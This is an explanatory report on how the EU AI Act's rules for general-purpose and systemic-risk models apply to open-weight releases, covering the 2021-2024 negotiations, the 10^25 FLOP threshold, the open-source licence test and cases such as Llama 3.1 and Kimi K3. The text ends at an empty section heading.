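# How the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to open-weight AI models

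## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and what an open-weight release is

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications, and it grades them by how much harm their use could do. Its fifth chapter concerns something further upstream: general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which developers build such products. A model becomes a system once someone adds the other parts it needs, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act. (The Commission is the EU's executive body.)

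The chapter places fewer obligations on developers who release a model under an open licence, but this relief does not extend to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download it. It is unclear what these duties can achieve once other people have copies, or how close they bring Europe to having a public authority examine models before release.

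The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products, but it sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add one. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large body of data takes about that much compute. The threshold does not decide unusual cases. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the threshold falls inside it if its range of tasks is exceptionally wide.

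### Weights, hosting and download

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, which developers call parameters or weights, usually interchangeably. Training adjusts the numbers little by little until the model's output fits the training data, so they contain whatever the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the architecture (the layout of the network) and a fairly short program can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes. That is far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer can hold, but anyone who can rent a few servers can run the model.

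A developer that hosts its model keeps the weights on machines it controls. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can see and filter requests and replies, block abusive customers, quickly replace the model with a corrected version, or switch it off. A developer that publishes the weights uploads the files to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and other people then run the model on their own hardware. Cloud companies can also host a published model for their customers, with whatever filters they choose, or none.

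Whoever has the weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. This usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write in the style of its discharge letters. The same technique can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the examples and test the result, but it will usually not know when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

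Nobody can take back a model once its weights are published. The developer can delete its upload and end the licence, which will stop new users who obey the law. But copies that people have already downloaded keep working without contacting the developer, and anyone who has one can upload it again under a new name or merge it into another model. A safer version reaches only the people who choose to install it. The powers that the European Commission lists include requiring a provider to recall a model from the market. If thousands of people have already copied the weights, a recall could end the provider's own distribution but do little else.

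### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence. The Act uses "open-source" more narrowly, to require a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, the developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, even if anyone can download the weights.

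Neither term implies that the developer has published the training data. The Commission says it holds open-source developers to two duties about data and copyright because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about a model's training data or how the developer dealt with copyrighted works.

The Act has no separate category for open-weight models. A provider's duties depend on the model's licence and risk class, and releasing the weights determines neither. Two providers can therefore have quite different duties even though neither can recall its weights, because one model has an open licence and the other's licence contains a single commercial restriction.

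### The three tiers of duties

The provider of a general-purpose model with no open licence and no systemic-risk classification has five baseline duties. It must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, sets out the first four.

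Of the baseline duties, only the copyright policy and the training summary apply to an openly licensed model. The Commission's guidelines base this exemption on the Act's preamble, which says that open models help research and growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high degree of transparency. The exemption therefore removes paperwork whose purpose is partly served by publication. It does not remove any duty to make a model safe, because the baseline list contains no such duty.

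The Act adds safety obligations for models with systemic risk. Their providers must meet all the baseline obligations regardless of licence, and must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the evaluation to include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

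Under Article 53, the open-source exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." An openly licensed model that is classified as having systemic risk therefore moves directly from the lightest set of duties to the heaviest.

These heavier duties also apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run and which includes any later work the provider does on the same model. The Commission expects the provider to keep assessing and reducing risk through development, release and use. A company that hosts its model can monitor users and intervene to meet this duty, but a company that has published the weights still has the duty after giving up most of its ability to do either.

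### Provider and placing on the market

All these duties fall on the provider, and most apply only if the provider has placed a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions of both terms. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge.

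EU product law has long used these terms, which fit physical goods more neatly than free downloads. The Commission's guidelines give uploading a model for the first time to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download in the EU as an example of placing it on the market. If company A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that company C runs, A is the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not become the provider of the models on its site merely by storing them. When a consortium commissions a model from several contributors, the provider will usually be the consortium's coordinator, though the Commission wants to judge such cases individually.

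A developer can come under the rules by uploading a model, by offering it through an API, cloud service, chatbot or mobile app, or by using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others. The rules bind providers both inside and outside the EU, so a developer that uploads a model from California or Hangzhou is covered if people in Lyon can download it.

The words "commercial activity" leave some cases unclear. A company that gives its weights away to win users for its other products is clearly acting in the course of business, but a university group that publishes a model with its research paper may not be. The Commission touches on the issue only in a footnote explaining why the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP differs from the figure it proposed in the consultation. Several of its earlier example models, trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, came from non-commercial developers,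 such as academic groups and research non-profits, that trained them purely for research. The Commission judged those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The footnote suggests the Commission's attitude towards such models but does not exempt them.

### The AI Office, the guidelines and the Code of Practice

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has no separate legal personality, and references to it in the Act mean the Commission. National authorities enforce many of the Act's rules on AI systems, but only the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. A developer of an open-weight model therefore deals with the Commission rather than with 27 national authorities. The Office also encourages developers, especially those of systemic-risk models, to talk to it informally during training.

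The guidelines of 18 July 2025 set out how the Commission reads the chapter: which models it covers, who counts as a provider, which licences qualify for the open-source exemptions and what to expect from enforcement. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that hundreds of stakeholders gave input during a month of public consultation that spring. The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may disagree with the Commission. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider can interpret "provider" or "open-source" differently, but it would have to defend that interpretation against the Commission, which can fine it. The Commission can also revise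 or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change. That includes the 10^23 mark, which, unlike the 10^25 presumption, is not in the Act.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what providers should do in practice. Independent experts wrote it and delivered it to the Commission on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission and the member states have since confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

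### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but hardly any of it applied on that day. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

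The Commission has made clear that the duties applied during the year in between, even though it could not yet enforce them. A company that published a new model in October 2025, for example, had to comply from the day of the upload. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the makers of high-risk AI systems more time, and their main duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows.

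Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Meta, for example, published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, nine days before the Act entered into force. Meta reports that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta does not have to meet the chapter's duties for this model until August 2027, by which time anyone will have been able to download it for three years.

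The Commission also does not expect providers of older models to retrain them, or to make them "unlearn" material, where that is impossible or where details of the training data are missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. The provider must disclose and justify any such case. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a new version that Meta itself fine-tuned from the 2024 weights would keep the 2027 deadline, but a model from a new training run would not.

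The deadline is harder to determine for versions that other people make. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* covers the easy cases. If the original and the modified version both came out before August 2025, both providers have until 2027 to comply, and if both came out later, neither gets the extra time. A version of Llama 3.1 405B made today fits neither case. This does not affect most modifiers, because the Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change is very large, roughly one that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

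## How the open-source exemption was negotiated, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no open-source exemption and little need for one, because it had no rules for general-purpose models. Once the member states and then the European Parliament began to add duties for these models, open-source developers asked for relief, and the negotiators had to decide how powerful a model could be and still qualify.

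An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each first amends the Commission's proposal, and their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a single text. Spain negotiated for the Council in the second half of 2023, when it held the rotating six-month presidency, and Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led for the Parliament. The three institutions do not normally publish their working drafts, so most of what outsiders know about the bargaining over open source comes from leaks.

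### Three opening positions

The Commission's 2021 proposal aimed to regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. A developer's choice of licence made no difference, according to *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems?* by Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open sharing online. A model that could do many things was outside the rules unless someone could use it in a high-risk system. The proposal did not single out the largest models.

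France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. Its definition expressly included systems placed on the market as open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. In August 2022, Alex Engler wrote for the American think tank Brookings that regulating open-source models was an "unusual, and harmful" step. He argued that legal liability would discourage people from developing these models, leaving more of AI's future to large technology companies and depriving researchers of models to study. Open Future traces the whole debate about open source and the Act to this article.

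The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), announced on 6 December 2022 as a "delicate balance", still had no clause on open source. It required general-purpose systems to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would write later. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, pure research, and providers that ruled out high-risk uses. Start-ups were therefore exempt under any licence, but giving a model away did not exempt a large company. Open Future thought providers might qualify for an exemption by using licences that forbid high-risk uses, but questioned whether anyone could enforce such licences. The Council again gave the most capable models no special treatment.

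The Parliament was the first of the three institutions to propose an open-source exemption. In September 2022, its legal affairs committee suggested exempting open-source systems until someone put them on the market for payment or used them for a high-risk purpose. Most of the duties would then fall on whoever had put the system on the market rather than on the original developer.

The full Parliament adopted a stricter position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The adopted text, published as European Parliament (2023), exempts "AI components" under free and open-source licences unless they form part of a high-risk system or one of a few other regulated kinds. The clause ends with theMEPs' exclusion, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models." The Parliament used "foundation models" for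 models trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks, close to what the Act now calls general-purpose models. It justified the exemption by citing Commission research that free and open-source software could contribute €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and by its wish to help small companies, academics and individuals.

The Parliament set no size threshold, so a university's small language model lost the exemption along with OpenAI's GPT-4. A new Article 28b listed the duties of foundation-model providers, including those with open licences. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models*, they would have had to register the model in an EU database before making it available. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), written when the text was still in committee, called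 the duties "very difficult to meet for all but the largest players". It also found that Article 28b, which covered open-source models, contradicted the preamble, which held that putting open-source components on a public repository was not placing them on the market, so a developer who uploaded a model could not tell which applied.

Open Future attributed the Parliament's strictness to the release of GPT-4 and new chatbots from Microsoft and Google while members were working on the text.

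### What open-source and civil society groups asked for

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, had already suggested that the Act exempt open-source general-purpose models that are not commercial services, if their developers give companies building on them the information those companies need to comply. The final exemption is based on much the same idea.

In July 2023, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future set out their joint position in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. GitHub and Hugging Face host much of the world's open code and models, and EleutherAI and LAION are non-profit research groups. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub warned that the Act might regulate open-source projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". The coalition feared obligations that were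 "structurally impractical to comply with", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face, GitHub and more unite to defend open source*.

The six wanted "proportional requirements" for foundation models that would take open-source development into account, not a complete exemption for open models. Open Future had already sketched a version in May. It would give all foundation models baseline duties and add more for models deployed at scale or offered commercially. Both sets of duties would apply to open models. So at least one member of the coalition had accepted, months before the deal, that the biggest models should not be exempt just because they were openly licensed.

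Others doubted that open release and safety were compatible at all. Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, quoted an AI expert who objected that there is no easy way to take responsibility for misuse of an open model. Civil society organisations focused on keeping general-purpose AI in the Act with meaningful duties. In a policy paper from the AI Now Institute, more than fifty experts and academics warned against narrow evaluations that would become a box-ticking exercise. Later, when the three largest member states tried to remove binding rules for foundation models, a group of AI experts warned the German government that this would make the Act a historic failure.

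### The Spanish presidency's tiers

On 17 October 2023 the Spanish presidency circulated a paper with possible compromises, including a three-tier proposal for foundation models. Euractiv's *EU countries headed to tiered approach on foundation models amid broader compromise* (2023) described the paper the next day. Under the proposal, every developer would document its model, its training and the results of internal adversarial testing. Outside experts would also test "very capable" models, which the presidency proposed to identify by computing power. A third set of duties would apply to general-purpose systems with very many business or private users.

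None of these tiers depended on the licence. They also let the Parliament keep strict rules for the most powerful models while sparing the rest, and the Parliament accepted this approach. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that agreement on tiers seemed likely after the trilogue of 24 October. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a letter in which researchers, think tanks and civil society groups backed the Spanish approach.

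In early November the presidency turned the idea into draft obligations, with a stricter set for "high-impact" models, Euractiv reported. A companion proposal would have given the Commission sole power to investigate developers and let it demand access to a model. The Commission would have had to use adversarial evaluations for high-impact models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). It would therefore have arranged tests of the most powerful models itself, whereas Article 55 now makes the provider responsible for testing.

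### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three-country paper

Two young European companies had the most to lose from rules on foundation models: Mistral AI, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models. Mistral had published the weights of its first model in September 2023. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that followed the negotiations, wrote that Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the cost of compliance. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers.

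Aleph Alpha, two other companies and a federation of AI associations set out their position in European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), dated the day of the October trilogue. They rejected the compute threshold and proposed dividing models by openness instead. All developers would document their models and test them internally. Those who also published the model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would face "no further obligations". Developers of closed models would need outside testing before market entry and would have to send the results to the AI Office. The publication requirement was subject to intellectual property and business secrets, so a company could have claimed the lighter regime while withholding a good deal.

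American companies lobbied too. Google (2023) wanted the law to state only the objective of dealing with new risks from new capabilities. Under its proposal, voluntary codes would settle how to assess those risks and which models to cover.

The talks ran into trouble in mid-November. France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) opposed a two-tier approach and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to produce model cards, which describe a model's capabilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce sanctions later if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the breaches.

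The governments gave two reasons. They argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, which was the logic of the Commission's 2021 proposal. They also wanted rules that would let European companies become competitors in AI.

This paper is better evidence of pressure against regulating foundation models in general than of lobbying for the open-source exemption in particular. Its timing and its concern for European competitors are consistent with the companies having written it, but its contents differ from the statement Aleph Alpha had signed three weeks earlier. The governments did not mention open source, which was central to the companies' proposal. They also went further in rejecting binding rules, because the companies had accepted outside testing and audits for closed models.

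### The deal of December 2023

On 19 November the Commission tried to save the tiers by circulating a compromise that applied them to general-purpose models and added codes of practice for those with systemic risk. The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only if it came with basic legal obligations, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*. Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue left, and told a panel discussion covered in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that "there are strong forces at play here."

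The last trilogue began on 6 December. A draft of that date later leaked, and European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that the drafters had not yet settled how to exempt open models. It contains two versions of the exemption:

- One, near the start of the Act, took openly licensed models out of the regulation altogether, then brought back the training summary, the duties for systemic-risk models and, in square brackets, the copyright policy. The brackets marked wording still under discussion.
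- The other, among the baseline duties, only lifted those duties. It described the licence by what it must allow (access, use, modification and distribution) and did not use the words "open source". It also kept one duty, "1(e)", that no longer existed in the draft.

Both versions, however, left the largest models subject to the systemic-risk duties. The first excluded those duties from the exemption, while under the second a separate paragraph denied the exemption to any model with systemic risk. A draft recital, part of the explanatory preamble, suggests why. It lists "release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, so the drafters evidently thought that how a developer releases a model can affect the danger.

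After about 22 hours of talks, the negotiators provisionally agreed on the rules for models, and they settled the rest of the Act on 8 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reproduced the press summary of the open-source terms, which followed the first version. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both criticised the rules earlier, worked in the open-source field.

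Euractiv reported that the French, German and Italian governments received the agreement coldly, and that EU countries informally tried to influence the text while officials finished the technical drafting. The substance of the agreement nevertheless remained intact. The Parliament adopted the regulation in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

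### How 10^25 became the dividing line

The Parliament's text of June 2023 brought compute into the negotiations but gave no figure, defining "large training runs" only as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold". Spain then proposed using compute to identify very capable models. At the end of October, President Biden's executive order on AI required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

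The leaked draft of 6 December set the European threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure, without explaining the choice. Because the draft defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, the threshold had to mark where the leading models of the day began. After the deal, the Commission indicated that the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put both below 10^26, so under the American figure the strictest duties would probably have applied to no existing model. The 10^25 threshold therefore seems to have been chosen more to include those two models than to mark the point at which models become dangerous.

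The leaked draft also allowed capabilities to be judged with benchmarks, and the Commission could designate a model using criteria in an annex. The criteria in the final version, the European Union's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, and market reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The leaked draft also included a figure of one billion parameters, but as a sign that a model is general-purpose, not that it poses systemic risk.

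Compute has a practical advantage over benchmark scores and user numbers because a developer can usually calculate it before the model is finished. The leaked draft relied on this, since it required providers to give notice within two weeks of knowing that their model would meet the criteria. Benchmark scores require a working model, and user numbers are available only after release and may never be known for an open-weight model.

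The European AI Forum had objected that compute does not correlate with capability or risk, that developers could evade the threshold, and that lawmakers would have to keep updating it. Its statement mistakenly described the measure as operations per second, which is a computer's speed, whereas the Act counts the total operations used in training. The objection about updating was still fair, and the leaked draft let the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

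Excluding systemic-risk models from the exemption had little effect on open-source developers at the time. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published in September 2023, was among the largest open-weight language models then available. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, well under half the threshold. The first prominent open-weight model above the threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, appeared eleven days after the EU published the finished Act.

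### What each side won

The final wording of Article 53(2) combines the two drafts, taking the phrase "free and open-source licence" from one and the list of what the licence must allow from the other. It exempts open-source models only from the duties to provide technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) also exempts them from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, "unless the general-purpose AI models present systemic risks". The leaked draft's articles on models did not require a representative. Article 55 has no open-source exception.

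This was close to the tiers the open-source coalition had wanted, and Creative Commons' *EU AI Act final version appears to include promising changes* (2023) called the outcome promising compared with the Parliament's text. Open Future, however, thought the exemption for smaller models went too far. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller argued that well-run open-source projects produce documentation anyway. He argued that lifting the duty to provide it would let open models be less transparent than proprietary ones and would tempt companies to adopt open licences just to avoid the duty. Keller wanted the negotiators to drop the exemption for models and rely on the tiers alone.

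Aleph Alpha and its allies had proposed requiring documentation and internal testing for every foundation model, but the Act requires neither for open models below the compute threshold. They still had to accept the requirements for a copyright policy and a summary of training content. They lost on models above the threshold, where open models get no exemption and compute remains the main test of systemic risk.

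France, Germany and Italy failed to stop either the tiers or the binding duties, but some of their plan remains in the voluntary Code of Practice and the one-year delay before fines.

The Parliament gave up its demand for safety duties on foundation models of every size, and in return got legal obligations for the most powerful ones, whatever their licence. Those obligations were also the main demand of the researchers and civil society groups, who did not get the compulsory outside testing in the Spanish drafts. A late change also reduced the Commission's power. In the leaked draft, a provider of a systemic-risk model that did not follow an approved code had to show other means of compliance "for approval of the Commission". Article 55 now says "for assessment by the Commission".

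## What the open-source exemption removes and which licences qualify

The final Act contains two open-source exemptions. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models. The exemption for systems is worded more broadly, but it does almost nothing for a developer that publishes model weights.

### The exemption for AI systems

In the final text published by the Council of the EU, Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring, and Article 50 requires chatbot providers, for example, to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about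 the EU AI Act*, written for Linux Foundation Europe, points out that it covers only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, which have no obligations under the Act anyway.

Weights alone are a model, not a system, so a developer that uploads them has to rely on the exemption for models in Article 53(2). If the developer also publishes a free chat application built on the model, that application is a system, and Article 50 applies to it whatever its licence. Article 25(4) exempts makers of open-source components for high-risk systems from some documentation requirements, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models.

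Some open models may also fall outside the Act under Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", whatever their licence. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's site, reads this as covering development "primarily aimed at" releasing a model as a scientific artefact. "Primarily" is looser than "sole", and a laboratory whose licence allows commercial use may struggle to show that research was the only purpose.

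The guide also discusses the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, which suggests that supplying free software is not a commercial activity if the maker does not monetise it. If the same held for AI models, many openly licensed models would never count as placed on the market, and their developers would have no obligations under the AI Act. The guide does not treat this reading as binding on the AI Act, and there is good reason to doubt it. The exemption in Article 53(2) applies only to developers who do not monetise their models, so under this reading it would cover very few models.

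### What a qualifying model is spared and what it still owes

The exemption for models lifts three duties. One is to produce technical documentation covering the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Another is to give companies that build on the model separate information about its intended tasks, how to integrate it and what kind of data went into it.

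The exemption also frees providers outside the EU from having to appoint an authorised representative. Under Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this person or firm checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Without a representative, the AI Office may have no contact in the EU for a foreign open model.

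The provider still needs a copyright policy that identifies and respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU law. It must also still produce a training summary that follows the AI Office's template. Article 53(3) still requires it to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, because the exemption does not mention that provision.

In the table, "yes" means the duty applies, and "open licence" means a licence that passes the Commission's tests, including those on monetisation and publication.

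| Duty | Open licence, no systemic risk | No open licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model, Art. 53(1)(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
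| Cooperation with the authorities, Art. 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, Art. 54 | No | Yes, if based outside the EU | Yes, if based outside the EU |
| Notice to the Commission, Art. 52(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, Art. 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, Art. 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents, Art. 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
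| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure, Art. 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

### The licence test

If a licence withholds any of the four rights (access, use, modification and redistribution), the provider loses the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines explain what each involves:

- Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model free of charge.
- The provider must not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model. It may require them to credit it, and to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms.
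- People must be free to alter the model.
- They must be free to pass on the original or their own version, subject to limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

The guidelines also list terms that disqualify a licence, including a restriction to research or non-commercial use, a ban on distribution, a requirement to get extra permission above a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

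A provider can take two kinds of safety measure and still qualify for the exemption. It may verify users before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This does little to control who ends up with the model, since the licence must let every verified user pass it on. The provider may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not single out particular groups.

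The Commission allows safety terms in a licence, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in its guidelines that a licence should allow use without restrictions other than attribution and sharing on the same terms. Allowing safety terms also departs from the usual meaning of "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. The Commission gives no example of an acceptable safety term. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would presumably be acceptable, but a long acceptable-use policy that also protects the provider's reputation might not be.

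### Monetisation and publication

A provider that makes money from access to a model does not qualify for the exemption, even if the licence is open. Recital 103 of the Act excludes components that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", such as through technical support or the use of personal data. Recitals help to interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Uploading a model to an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation, and neither do transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law are firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover.

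Read literally, the recital could exclude any company that sells support for its open model. The guidelines are less strict. They exclude a provider if users must buy support to get the model or make it work, if commercial use costs money while academic use is free, or if the model is available only on the provider's own site and users pay or see advertisements there. Providers may sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features. A company can therefore probably publish its weights and charge for access through its own API, a common business model among open-weight developers.

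The guidelines, however, are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital permits data use that serves only the security, compatibility or interoperability of the software, while the guidelines mention only security and rule out any commercial gain. A download form that asks for a name and email address is therefore safe only if the provider uses the answers solely for security. The same limit applies to the user verification that the guidelines allow.

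Finally, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage, clearly enough for other people to use and modify the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The exemption removes the formal duty to give information to downstream companies, but the provider must publish much of the same information to qualify for it.

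### Apache, Llama and Kimi

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, both written for ordinary software, let people do nearly anything with the material as long as they keep the legal notices. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, both are likely to qualify, and so is OpenMDW, a newer licence designed for models. A developer that chooses one of them still has to meet the other conditions. For example, weights released under the MIT licence without a description of the model's limitations would not be exempt.

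Meta's Llama 3.1 licence lets most people use, change and share the model. However, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Few companies are that large, but the clause still withholds rights from some users, and it matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The Hugging Face guide lists Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model whose licence has the same clause, as not exempt.

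The Chinese company Moonshot AI has moved further from an open licence as its models have improved. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence, which adds the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2. This is a borderline case because the Commission allows attribution requirements but excludes restrictions that depend on the number of users, and the condition is both. Duan (2025) also found the condition unclear, asking in *A new kind of badgeware license*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's licence discussion list, whether it would apply to someone who merely used Kimi to clean a dataset for training another model.

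Kimi K3 is an easier case. Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-parameter model's weights in July 2026 and dropped the K2 wording (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to resell the model as a cloud service. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes requiring a separate commercial licence for one kind of use, so K3 is open-weight but not open-source under the Act. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). That model would not qualify either if its licence contains the same condition.

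### Two ways to lose the exemption

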